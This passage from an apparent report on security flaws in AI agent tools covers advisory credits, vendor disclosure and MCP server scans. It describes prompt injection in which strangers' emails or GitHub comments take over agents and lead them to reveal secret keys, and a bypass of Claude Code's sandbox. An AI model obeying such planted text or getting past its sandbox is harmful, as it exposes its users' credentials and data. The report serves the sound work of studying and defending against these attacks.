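Since the tally, Vincent Koc has become chief architect at the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs the project. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, Koc recalls being ignored by Steinberger and wondering, "how else can I get his attention? Security." Someone who looked up the credited accounts today would probably count Koc's nine findings as the maintainers' own, although he apparently made them as an outsider.

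Security companies are the easiest finders to identify because they publicise their work. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026), researchers at the company DepthFirst found a flaw in late January, around the time the first advisories appeared. Academics are harder to count because Fort does not group anyone by university, and academic findings may appear in a paper without becoming an advisory. In the February paper *Agents of Chaos*, for example, twenty researchers spent two weeks attacking six OpenClaw agents. Steinberger objects that they had switched off the protections. Steinberger also sees the paper's main lesson as being that people who share an agent share its powers, and argues that this is part of the design and not a bug.

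Maintainers are probably underrepresented in advisory credits. OpenClaw's team uses automatic checks, including an AI tool from OpenAI, to catch mistakes before new code joins the project. Flaws caught this way never reach users, so they need no advisory and nobody is credited.

No comparable tally seems to exist for Claude Code, Cursor or LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. Their mix of finders may differ from OpenClaw's, especially for Claude Code and Cursor, which are commercial products with paid security staff.

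### AI help and missing credits

Credits for flaws in software generally also name very few AI systems. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) collects credits from the CVE list, the advisories of 17 software makers and several other programmes and databases. It identifies 41,299 different finders, of whom 39,597 are people and 1,649 are teams or organisations. Only 14 are AI systems, and 10 are other automated tools. Each finder counts once, however many flaws they found, and people who use AI count as people.

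Researchers who use AI to find flaws may be common. VulnCheck's *ai assisted vulnerability discovery* describes a flaw in ActiveMQ, a program for passing messages between systems, that Naveen Sunkavally found with help from Anthropic's model Claude. Sunkavally reports always using Claude for a first look at source code. A credit naming only Sunkavally would omit Claude's help.

Public claims by AI companies have the opposite problem. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, a tally for January to April 2026, counts about 26 public CVEs for AISLE and roughly 150 more that AISLE claimed. Neither number measures AISLE's work well, because some claims may be inflated and a tally of CVEs misses flaws that have only a GitHub advisory. Sonatype's entry for AISLE lists OpenSSL, curl and five other projects but not OpenClaw.

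AI help is easier to see in fixes, because coding assistants often add their names to the changes they help write. Segal and colleagues searched for these credits in the code changes linked from GitHub's reviewed advisories. They found 448 advisories in which a change directly credited an AI tool, most often Claude, then GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Another 21 came from projects that had only set-up files for such tools, which is weaker evidence. They discarded 29 more because a person's name matched a tool's. The true number is probably higher, since the count depends on what the developer or tool recorded. These traces show who helped with the fix, not who found the flaw.

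Human finders can also be missing from the records. GitHub displays a credit only after the credited account accepts it, and the credit may then be lost when GitHub issues a CVE number for the flaw. *Never Emitted* (2026) examines 238 CVE records that GitHub issued, all linked to advisories that publicly credit someone, and finds no credits in any of them. The CVE format has an optional field for credits, and GitHub filled in two other optional fields, severity and type of weakness, in all 238. Finders did not cause this gap by staying anonymous, since their credits were already in GitHub's system.

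Lbath and colleagues' count of 10,326 credited finders in 2026 relied mainly on the CVE list, so it probably missed many of the people who report flaws through GitHub. Agent tools are especially prone to this undercount because so many of them are on GitHub.

### Advisories without a CVE number

Some flaws in agent tools have no CVE record because a maintainer can publish a GitHub advisory without requesting a CVE number. OpenClaw published more than 200 advisories in about three weeks, and most had no number.

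VulnCheck, a company that sells information about flaws and is authorised to issue CVE numbers, called "dibs" on 170 OpenClaw advisories, Gooding reports. Calling dibs is an informal way for an issuer to tell the others that it plans to examine a flaw and may give it a number. VulnCheck had first written to two OpenClaw maintainers. One did not answer, and the other replied, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks." MITRE refused the request, saying that dibs apply to individual flaws, not to everything from one busy project.

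An outside issuer that works from somebody else's advisories may not know who found a flaw. GCVE (2026), a database of flaw records, has an entry for CVE-2026-28464, which VulnCheck issued for a flaw in OpenClaw. The entry lists discovery as "unknown", although it links to the project's advisory. The mcp-remote record had more information because the finder worked for the issuer.

The gap extends beyond OpenClaw. In *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, Costa examined all 1,352 advisories that GitHub reviewed for Python packages between January and June 2026, excluding withdrawn ones. Of these, 167 (12%) had no CVE number. The share was 20% for AI software (69 of 347) and 10% for everything else (98 of 1,005). Costa writes for Safety, which sells a database that includes flaws without CVE numbers, so the company benefits from the finding. Costa does not say which projects the 69 came from, so a single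 project's habits could account for much of the difference.

How a missing CVE number affects users depends on their tools. Dependabot can send a warning about a reviewed advisory whether or not it has a CVE number. Many of the scanners that large companies use work only from CVE numbers, so they can miss the flaw. Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore thought MITRE had been too strict with VulnCheck, since many organisations still ignore anything without a CVE. Alexandre Dulaunoy, head of security research at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, saw no need for a second number when a documented public advisory already existed. Dulaunoy's approach would work if companies used tools that read several databases, but for now Bressers's point is more practical.

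The totals also depend on who issues the records. According to GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*, the company issued 35% more CVE records in 2025 than the year before, while the whole list grew by 21%. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* proposes a trial that would let leading AI companies issue CVE numbers for flaws they discover. That could add many records quickly, because Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers by 2 November 2026, and only 733 CVE numbers and GitHub advisories had resulted.

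### Busy projects and thorough audits

In the Python data, one project, PraisonAI, accounts for more than a third of all the AI advisories Costa counted. Its developers publish this framework for building agents as several packages, which together had 120 advisories. Without them, AI software's share of all the Python advisories would fall from 26% to 18%. The single package with the most advisories was Open-webui, a chat interface that people run on their own servers, with 78. The PraisonAI package came second with 76.

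PraisonAI's advisories also arrived in bursts, with 38 on 18 June alone. Several are written in the same style, tracing the dangerous input through the code line by line. Costa concludes that someone was auditing the project systematically but could not tell from the advisories whether AI was involved. The LangChain packages had only six advisories in the same six months. LangChain may well be safer, but a twentyfold difference in advisories is poor evidence of that when PraisonAI has just had a thorough audit.

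Costa repeated the count without PraisonAI, and the monthly number of AI advisories still rose from 16 in January to 47 in June, spread over 20 projects, so that one audit doesn't explain the growth. The surge in GitHub's wider database is also too large for one project to explain. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed advisories published in 2026 by 23 September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years, and OpenClaw accounts for only 6% of the 2026 total. People are reporting more flaws in more projects, but these figures don't show how much of the increase comes from more flaws and how much from more searching.

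People look for flaws where finding them brings rewards. Steinberger, who has an obvious interest in making a long list of flaws look like a side effect of fame, writes that "every CVE against OpenClaw is a career trophy". Other evidence is consistent with this. Koc says that people copied other contributors' proposed changes to OpenClaw to earn badges that maintainers used as a sign of trust. Most projects in GitHub's database have a single advisory, while OpenClaw has 629 and TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has 421. Finding similar flaws in an obscure connector brings a researcher much less recognition, so those flaws may go unreported.

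A count also doesn't show how serious the flaws are. In Costa's data, none of the 26 advisories for pypdf, a library for handling PDF files, was rated high or critical, compared with 87% of those for the main PraisonAI package.

A long list of advisories can be a good sign, because a project needs a working process to receive reports, fix the flaws and publish the results. Every advisory for open-webui and the PraisonAI packages lists a fixed version, whereas 48 of the 258 advisories for Python and npm packages in the older collection by Shifat and colleagues had no fix. This comparison favours the busy projects, but maintainers usually wait for a fix before they publish. The flaws they have neglected are therefore the least likely to appear, and a project that never answers its reports may have no advisories at all.

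## What happens to reports that vendors receive

A finder's report leads to a public advisory only if the tool's maker reads it, agrees that it describes a security flaw, fixes the flaw and chooses to publish. The maker, called the vendor if it is a company, can stop at any of these steps. Outsiders usually can't tell where it stopped, because neither a rejected report nor an unannounced fix produces an advisory.

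### What the written policies accept

Many vendors publish rules on which flaws outsiders may report and whether they pay for reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for such rules at 264 companies with substantial AI products, taken from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They checked bug bounty platforms, search engines, company websites and security.txt files, which websites use to tell researchers where to send reports. They found 168 documents, ranging from full bounty rules to a bare email address.

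Of these companies, 48 mentioned AI flaws. The researchers split the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by topic. Two of them labelled the same 100 passages separately, and their agreement was 0.816 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One of them then labelled the rest alone.

No reporting channel was found for 96 of the companies (36%). Another 40% paid for reports, 16% accepted them without paying, and 21 companies gave only a contact. Only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among companies that make the underlying models, 48% mentioned AI and 8% lacked a channel.

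Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into 46 "proactive" ones, which explain how to report AI flaws, 115 "silent" ones, whose policies don't mention them, and 103 "restrictive" ones. "Restrictive" is too harsh a label for most of the last group, since 96 of the 103 are the companies with no reporting channel and only seven explicitly refused AI reports. The boundaries between the groups are approximate, because those seven and the 46 proactive companies add up to 53, while only 48 companies reportedly mention AI.

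A vendor may fix AI flaws even if its policy does not mention them. Cursor, whose policy does not, fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection and published a GitHub advisory about it.

The policies that do name AI flaws differ in which ones they accept:

| Kind of flaw | Policies that name it | Policies that accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 (100%) |
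| Model extraction (copying a private model by questioning it) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| Jailbreaks (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 11 | 3 (27%) |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 7 | 1 (14%) |

Ten companies accept reports of prompt injection. They are 71% of those whose policies name it but less than 4% of the whole sample, so the percentages are easy to misquote. Still, vendors were most willing to accept flaws described by their consequences, such as one customer reading another's data, and least willing to accept those described by what the model did. They may therefore be more likely to accept a report of a stolen password than one of prompt injection, even if the attack is the same.

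Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight saw no demonstrated harm, seven considered the behaviour normal for the product, and five objected that researchers could not reproduce the behaviour reliably. Two, including OpenAI, argued that there was nothing they could directly patch.

Gartner's lists favour established companies, so the study offers little evidence about the individual developers who write many connectors. It also stops in August 2025, when policies were changing quickly; at least 20 companies had revised their rules on AI in 2024 alone. The volume of reports has since become a problem too. In July 2026, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

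Some of those reports deserve rejection. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* describes one that warned of a crash but triggered it only by calling an internal function directly, bypassing the safeguards that normally surround it. Other reports assumed that an attacker had already broken in by an unrelated route. A maintainer who has read a dozen of these may be slow to open the next one, even though it could describe a real flaw.

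### How many vendors reply

In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested 63 applications in which a language model manages someone's email, and found that a stranger's message could take control of the agent in all of them. Of the 67 vendors they notified, 22 formally acknowledged the risk, including the makers of all four major frameworks in the study. The notices had led to 16 CVE numbers by the time the paper appeared.

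Vendors can acknowledge a report without fixing the flaw. Wu and colleagues blocked the attack with a prototype that checked the real state of the mailbox before acting. They write that existing email applications do not make this check and remain exposed.

Smaller projects are harder to notify. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 MCP servers that anyone could reach over the internet in July 2026 and filed 68 advisories, giving maintainers 90 days before publication. When Padilla wrote up the results, 19 advisories were public and 49 were still unpublished. An advisory could be published because the maintainer had responded or because the 90 days had run out, so the 19 are not a count of fixes.

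Padilla has not yet published full response rates. Some maintainers fixed the flaw within 24 hours, others did not answer for weeks, and some had abandoned code that was still running on a public server. Many were individuals with no security contact. Where a project had not turned on private reporting, Padilla instead opened an issue in its bug tracker, which anyone can read if the project is public.

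It was also hard to tell whether a flaw was gone. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were unreachable three days later. Nine of those had been rated critical. An unreachable server may have been repaired, switched off or moved to a new address with the same flaw.

The largest set of reports comes from Anthropic, which uses Claude to search for flaws in all kinds of open-source software, not just agent tools. By 22 May 2026 it had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 fixes. Of those, 88 had a CVE number or a GitHub advisory, so most known fixes got a public record, at least when a large company found the flaws and kept track of them.

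By November, about 14% of Anthropic's reports had led to a public record, up from about 6% in May. Slow maintainers only partly explain the low share, because many reports were recent and finders have backlogs too. Anthropic lists 6,009 findings that outside security firms had confirmed as real, but maintainers had received only 1,862 of them. Anthropic itself had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings, and notes that some of these may be false alarms.

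### Rewards and fixes without a public record

The researcher Aonan Guan has published two detailed accounts of reports to large vendors that ended without an advisory. One of the flaws, which Guan found with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, affected three agents that work on projects hosted on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three read text that strangers can write, such as comments and the titles of proposed changes, and Guan showed that this text could make them reveal the passwords and keys they work with. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the findings.

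| Tool | Reward | Vendor's response | CVE or advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Blocked one command and expanded the security notes in the documentation | None |
| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added protective wording to the model's instructions | None |
| Copilot Agent | $500 | Called it a known architectural limitation | None |

The rewards bear little relation to how severe the flaws are. Anthropic received the report in October 2025, raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100 in November, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, had listed an Anthropic programme paying up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous topics. That programme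 had a different purpose, but the larger reward gives researchers a reason to test the model instead of the tools built around it.

GitHub first told Guan that the problem was a known issue it could not reproduce, then paid in March 2026. Guan says that neither Anthropic's nor Google's change removed the underlying weakness, because both agents kept more powers than their task required. Guan had not tried to fully bypass Anthropic's fix, so the judgement about that fix is based on the tool's design rather than a second successful attack.

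A vendor's policy doesn't always predict how it handles a report. Piao and colleagues put Anthropic and Google among the nine companies most supportive of AI reports and Cursor among the silent ones, but Cursor published an advisory for its prompt injection flaw and Anthropic and Google did not.

The other dispute concerns the sandbox in Claude Code, a barrier that limits which internet addresses the assistant's commands can reach. Guan found a way past it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Guan objects that Anthropic assigned no CVE number and left the flaw out of its release notes. Anthropic replied that its own security team had already found and fixed the flaw. It says it put the fix in a public code repository on 27 March 2026 and released it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March, three days before Guan's report arrived. It closed the report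 as a duplicate.

Anthropic's dates are evidence against the suggestion that it fixed the flaw because of Guan's report and then denied Guan the credit, but they don't address the complaint about users. By Anthropic's own account, the flaw was in the product for more than five months, because the sandbox had been available since 20 October 2025. Guan gives the first safe version as 2.1.90, not 2.1.88, a disagreement that an advisory would have settled.

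An earlier flaw in the same sandbox, where a setting meant to block all internet access allowed all of it, does have a public record. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) lists the affected software as sandbox-runtime, a library that Anthropic publishes separately, and credits the GitHub user bendrucker with the report. The entry does not mention Claude Code, which uses the library, so someone who looked up their version of Claude Code would have found no warning.

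An advisory tells users that they were exposed, which matters even when a product updates itself, as Claude Code can. A company whose sandbox was open for five weeks may want to check its logs and change its passwords, but it won't know to do so if nobody tells it. There is a reasonable case for skipping the advisory when updates are automatic, since most users get the fix without doing anything and a notice might help attackers find those who haven't updated. Being the first to find a flaw doesn't justify a vendor's silence, since many vendors publish the flaws they find in their own software.

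### Whether prompt injection is a flaw or a property of the product

Many of these decisions reflect a disagreement about what counts as a flaw. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Vendors argue that this leaves no faulty line of code to correct. Training and filters make an attack less likely to succeed but do not rule it out. OpenAI's policy, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, excludes model problems because they are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google's policy describes abuse risks as "often inherent to product features" and sends such reports to a separate programme.

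Researchers answer that a victim loses as much to prompt injection as to a conventional bug, since, as The Next Web points out, a thief can do the same things with a stolen key in both cases. In Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), researchers who reported flaws in AI browsers and assistants say vendors "almost universally" told them the flaws were not the vendor's problem, because prompt injection, browser weaknesses and user error all fell outside their security programmes. The vendors took responsibility only for the model, although the attacks worked through the combination of model, software and user.

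Part of the disagreement comes from treating jailbreaks and prompt injection as the same thing. In a jailbreak, the person typing gets the model to break its rules. Google says it excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. That reason does not apply to a prompt injection in which a stranger leaves a comment on a project and gets the project owner's keys, and Google's abuse programme does accept some prompt attacks.

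Guan partly agrees with the vendors, saying of the GitHub agents that "the prompt injection here is not a bug". But Guan objects to giving an agent secret keys and the power to run commands in the same place where it reads text from strangers. Those are choices in the software around the model, so a vendor can change them and record the change under a CVE number. Cursor did so, and the 16 CVE numbers from the email study show that issuers are willing to treat such cases as flaws.

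This seems the better way to draw the line, although it leaves hard cases. Removing a power can leave a product with little use, as with a coding agent that can't run commands. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* fairly points out that, in ordinary software, a function designed for trusted input is not faulty just because it trusts that input. The same defence works for an AI tool that only ever sees its owner's files, but it is much weaker for one that a vendor sells to read comments from the public. In another case, Anthropic drew the line in the vendor's favour by calling the way MCP launches local commands expected behaviour.

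The vendors' strongest remaining argument is that an advisory could mislead. If Google had published one that named the version with the new wording as fixed, scanners would have marked that version as safe, although Guan thinks the attack is still possible. But many of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected don't name a fixed version. A vendor could publish an advisory that lists the affected versions, describes what it has changed and warns that the risk remains.

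### What downstream projects can learn

If a vendor assigns a flaw an identifier, such as a CVE number, Dependabot can warn projects that use the affected version, and company scanners can flag it. Maintainers of forks or similar tools can compare the flaw's description with their own code. If the vendor considers the behavior intended, the information usually ends up in documentation, which scanners don't read, and in whatever the researcher publishes.

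Projects that use the GitHub agents choose which version to run, and many deliberately stay on one version so that a bad update can't reach them. Those projects don't get later protections automatically and have no advisory to prompt them to update. Guan expects similar flaws in Slack bots, email agents and any other tool that combines strangers' text with secret keys, but their developers will know to check only if they come across Guan's post. Some flaws are never fixed, as with an example SQLite database server that Anthropic had archived. A public record is then the only protection that copies of the code can get.

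One advantage of calling prompt injection inherent is that developers who believe no update will end it have a reason to limit what their agent can reach from the start, while those who receive a fixed version may install it and stop worrying. This only works if the vendor states the limitation prominently. The security notes Anthropic added would have helped people who set up the tool after the change, but did little for those who had already installed it.

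It can also be unclear who should pass on a report. Many applications use another company's model, and users often can't tell which one. A researcher may report a flaw to the application's maker when only the model's maker can reduce it. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward such reports or name the AI services they use and point researchers to the right policy.

Keeping quiet about a flaw used to have a clearer benefit, because attackers had to work out from a code change what it was for. AI agents have made that much easier. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's account of using AI agents to find a flaw from a rough idea of it, before the public fix was available. *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (InfoQ, 2026) reports his conclusion that open-source projects need to fix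 and release faster, since keeping a flaw secret until an agreed date no longer protects users as well. This is one person's experience, but the reasoning applies to the Claude Code sandbox. Anthropic's fix was public for four days before the company released it to users, so anyone watching the repository had a head start, as with mcp-remote.

Vendors may face more pressure to publish. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, then head of the CISA branch that coordinates flaw reports, said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE programme (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026). She has since joined Anthropic as its head of vulnerability disclosure. In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers since 11 September 2026 (a date listed in *Policy Pulse*, 2026) to give the authorities early warning, within 24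 hours, of flaws that attackers are actively using. This duty does not cover flaws that only a researcher has demonstrated, which, as far as anyone has reported, include those Guan found.

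## What mass scans and AI-run audits find

Advisories and vendor reports cover only the projects that somebody chose to examine, and researchers tend to choose famous ones. A mass scan runs the same software over thousands of projects, famous or not. Most MCP servers are obscure. The median server scanned in *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) had one GitHub star. Scans are therefore the main evidence about the servers that bounty hunters ignore.

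### How a mass scan works

Researchers start by collecting code, usually from GitHub or from directories of MCP servers. A program then flags passages that look dangerous by matching fixed patterns, asking a language model, or both. Finally, the researchers try to confirm the flagged cases by reading the code or running it on an isolated machine to see whether the flaw has the predicted effect. This step is slow, so they often check only a sample.

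Precision is the share of flagged cases that are genuine, and recall is the share of genuine flaws that the scanner flags:

- Precision = genuine flaws flagged ÷ all cases flagged
- Recall = genuine flaws flagged ÷ all genuine flaws in the code

Suppose a program has 10 flaws, and a scanner flags 20 passages, 8 of them genuine. Its precision is 8/20, or 40%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%. To measure precision, researchers only have to check what the scanner flagged. Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows how many flaws the code has, so researchers can measure it only against known flaws.

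Raising a scanner's precision often lowers its recall. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SCAN-MCP, a scanner in which a language model proposes flaws and fixed checks discard the doubtful ones. On a sample of 100 servers, it produced 150 reports, and the researchers reproduced the predicted effect for 124 of them, a precision of 82.7%. With the checks switched off, it produced 519 reports, of which they confirmed 168, or 32.4%. The checks had removed 325 reports that the researchers could not confirm, but also 44 genuine flaws. SCAN-MCP's recall on these servers is therefore at most 74% (124 of 168).

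The researchers ran four other scanners on the same 100 servers:

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Semgrep, which matches code patterns | 141 | 27 | 19.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model | 191 | 70 | 36.6% |
| A language model alone | 126 | 64 | 50.8% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 82.7% |

Zha and colleagues judged the reports from their own scanner as well as its rivals, so the ranking needs some caution. Cisco's scanner also had a different job, checking whether each tool's behavior matches its description. Tencent's scanner was less than half as precise as SCAN-MCP but found 43 confirmed flaws that SCAN-MCP missed, so a developer who ran only the most precise scanner would miss many flaws.

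Some flaws arise only when tools work together. A server can check each tool separately and still be unsafe if one tool creates a file that another uses without checking. SCAN-MCP reported 20 such combinations, and the researchers confirmed 19 of them, in nine of the 100 servers. When they ran only the last tool of each combination, the effect appeared in none of the 19 cases. A scanner that examines tools one at a time would probably have missed these flaws.

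SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports across all 10,121 servers in the collection. The sample is too different from the full collection to justify applying its 82.7% rate of genuine flaws to all the reports, which would give about 22,400. Servers with at least 50 tools account for 31% of the reported combinations in the full collection but none in the sample. Zha and colleagues don't make this estimate, and they count a flaw as confirmed only if someone has reproduced it.

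### Why the headline figures differ

In *Stars Don't Save You*, the security company TrendAI audited 9,695 MCP servers and flagged 5,832 of them (60%). For 3,573 of those, the only problem was a lack of authentication, meaning the server doesn't check who is using it. TrendAI did not consider this alarming enough on its own and set these servers aside, which left 2,259, or 23% of all the servers audited.

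Those 2,259 servers had 4,982 issues between them. The most common was still a lack of authentication, with 2,054 cases, because TrendAI counted it whenever a server also had another problem. In another 101 cases, a server ran code that its users supplied, as its developer had intended. TrendAI calls all 2,259 servers "confirmed", but it confirmed them through automated analysis with random manual checks.

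An earlier study by the same company suggests how often such analysis can be wrong. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used an AI agent built on Google's Gemini to search about 19,000 MCP repositories, and it reported 17,558 flaws. Another agent, using the same model, removed those that were obviously made up, leaving just over 15,000. The researchers picked 2,287 of these at random for an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to check, and it kept 438. They reviewed the 438 by hand and found that 93 were exploitable, or 4.1% of the 2,287.

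More than half of the 438 were mistakes about context. In some, the agent warned that a flaw would let people change a database, which the server already allowed. The researchers had also told the agent to ignore missing authentication, but it did not do so in 17% of cases.

The 4.1% is a share of the candidate flaws that the AI named, but Oliveira and Fiser apply it to the 19,000 repositories and estimate that about 770 flaws exist, or roughly 4% of repositories. Applied to the 15,000 candidates, the same rate gives about 610 flaws, in fewer than 610 repositories because some have several. The total could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 1,849 candidates that the Claude agent rejected. Oliveira and Fiser assume that the agent missed up to 40% of the genuine flaws, which raises their upper estimate to 1,650, but they did not measure how many it missed.

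Kraishan ran a pattern-matching scanner on 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry and measured its errors by labelling 414 results by hand, including 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. The scanner was right in 93% of the cases where it reported a dependency not pinned to a specific version, but in only 17% of the cases where it reported command injection. It had flagged command injection in 152 servers (1.06%), and correcting for false positives leaves about 25 (0.18%). Applying the same correction to each kind of problem lowers the share of servers with a high-severity problem from 11.1% to about 7.6%. Kraishan did all the labelling, and no one else has checked it.

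Nearly all of the remaining 7.6% comes from servers that are open to the network without authentication. Kraishan rates this as high severity, while TrendAI doesn't count a lack of authentication on its own. If Kraishan didn't count it either, the 7.6% would fall to about 0.7%.

Padilla tested servers running on the internet and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth, the login standard that MCP supports. This figure is much higher than Kraishan's partly because it counts the absence of one login method, and some of those servers may use another. Kraishan's scanner looked in source code for signs such as a setting that turns authentication off. Padilla also tested only servers that strangers can reach, while many others run only on their owner's machine, where a login matters less.

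The strictest count is in *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which scanned 39,884 repositories and included a flaw only if its system could demonstrate it from start to finish. It found 106 flaws unknown to the makers, and 67 of them had CVE numbers when the paper appeared. The study covers command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery, in which someone gets a server to contact addresses it should not. It excludes tools whose purpose is to run commands.

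| Study | What counts | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendAI | Any issue, including missing authentication | 5,832 of 9,695 servers | 60% |
| TrendAI | At least one issue besides missing authentication | 2,259 of 9,695 servers | 23% |
| Kraishan | Any high-severity pattern | 1,599 of 14,353 servers | 11.1% |
| Kraishan | The same, corrected for false alarms | Estimate | 7.6% |
| Kraishan | The same, without unauthenticated exposure | Estimate | 0.7% |
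| Sun and colleagues | New flaws that the system demonstrated | 106 flaws in 39,884 repositories | 0.3% at most |

These studies all cover MCP servers with public source code, but the highest share of servers reported as vulnerable is about 200 times the lowest. The highest figure mostly reflects risky settings. The lowest is a minimum because it excludes flaws that were already public, most kinds of flaw, and any that the system failed to demonstrate. A claim such as "a quarter of MCP servers are vulnerable" is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted as a vulnerability.

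Scan results also go out of date. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51% had changed their description, packages or network address. The registry keeps no record of changes to the tools themselves, so someone who reads a scan result may install different code from what the researchers scanned.

Because scans treat all projects alike, they can also test whether popular ones are safer. TrendAI found about the same average number of issues per server at every level of popularity. Kraishan found no overall link between stars and flagged problems, but among servers of similar size and age, those with more stars had somewhat fewer high-severity problems. Popular servers tend to be larger, so scanners have more code to flag, which probably hides this link in the overall figures. Obscure servers do not seem to be safer, so they probably have few advisories because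 people have searched them less.

### A test on OpenClaw's past advisories

Researchers can measure recall against the known flaws in OpenClaw's many advisories. Zhang and colleagues started with the 602 advisories published by 15 May 2026. They dropped 130 because they could not identify the code change that fixed the flaw, and 26 because the affected files contained no code that their scanners could read. For each of the remaining 446, they recovered the files as they stood just before the fix.

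They then split the advisories by date, using the 229 published before 1 April to write new scanning rules and the 217 published later to test them. They tested on separate advisories because a rule written to catch a particular flaw will catch that flaw, which doesn't show whether it will catch new ones.

The new rules extended two widely used code analysers, Semgrep and GitHub's CodeQL. On the 217 later advisories, Semgrep's recall rose from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. Results on the earlier advisories were within four percentage points of these, so the rules were not fitted only to the old cases. Standard rules do poorly on OpenClaw because they target mistakes typical of websites, while an agent does unusual things such as loading skills and running commands that a model has suggested. Semgrep's detections rose from 0 to 13 of the 15 flaws in which a program follows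 a file shortcut out of its permitted folder.

Part of the improvement may come from irrelevant warnings. Zhang and colleagues counted a flaw as detected if the analyser flagged anything in a file that the fix had changed, even if the warning concerned something else. They did this because a fix often rewrites a whole function, and it can be hard to tell which line was wrong. But a rule that flags many harmless lines scores well on such a test, and they had no files without flaws for comparison.

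The rules gave mostly false warnings on OpenClaw's current code. In a June 2026 version with 16,433 code files, Semgrep gave 3,473 warnings and CodeQL gave 3,756. The researchers checked 25 from each tool, and only three in each sample (12%) matched the kind of mistake the rule described. With samples this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 30%. Even a warning that matches may not point to an exploitable flaw.

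Many rules use a variable's name to judge whether its content comes from a stranger, so a name like "path" or "input" can lead them to treat a value as outside data when the program or its owner set it. The rules also look for a safety check in the same function as the risky operation, but large programs often keep such checks in a separate file. All six genuine warnings in the sample came from narrow rules, not from the broad rules that produced the most warnings. Because the researchers spread their sample across the rules instead of drawing it in proportion to the number of warnings, precision over all the warnings may be even lower than 12%.

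This method misses some flaws. If a list of forbidden commands lacks an entry, the code looks normal, and only someone who knows what the list should contain can see the gap. Even with the new rules, Semgrep found only 37.5% of incomplete lists and CodeQL found 50%. A language model or a person might catch this kind of flaw by asking what the list is for.

### What a stronger model changed for large companies

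In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own products and open-source software for security flaws. The model was much better at this than any public one. Anthropic bars companies controlled from China or Russia from using its models, so researchers could compare companies that had the model with companies that could not get it.

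*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, from November 2026, compares 13 companies with access to the model, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Apple, with 267 Chinese companies between October 2025 and September 2026. It measures how the monthly number of published flaws in each group's products changed after the model's launch and treats the difference as the effect of access. This works only if both groups' flaw counts would otherwise have grown at the same percentage rate. Two checks support that assumption. The counts did not diverge significantly in the months before the 13 companies had the model, and the same calculation with a pretend launch a year earlier showed no effect.

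Compared with the Chinese companies, companies with access to the model published about 120% more flaws, or about 36 extra per company each month on top of an average of 29. The increase was larger for flaws that could do the most damage. Flaws credited to a company's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32, the most direct sign that the model was responsible. Reports by outsiders, who did not have the model, also roughly tripled, so Glasswing was not the only cause.

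The increase was only about 40% relative to 26 large companies outside China that did not join at the launch, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. This comparison ends in May 2026 because Anthropic extended access to about 150 unnamed organisations in June, which may have included some of the 26. Much of the gap between this figure and the 120% increase relative to the Chinese companies may come from the shorter period, because the increase relative to the Chinese companies was also modest in the first two months, at roughly 27% and 68%. Adding Russian companies to the Chinese group made almost no difference, since they published only ten flaws.

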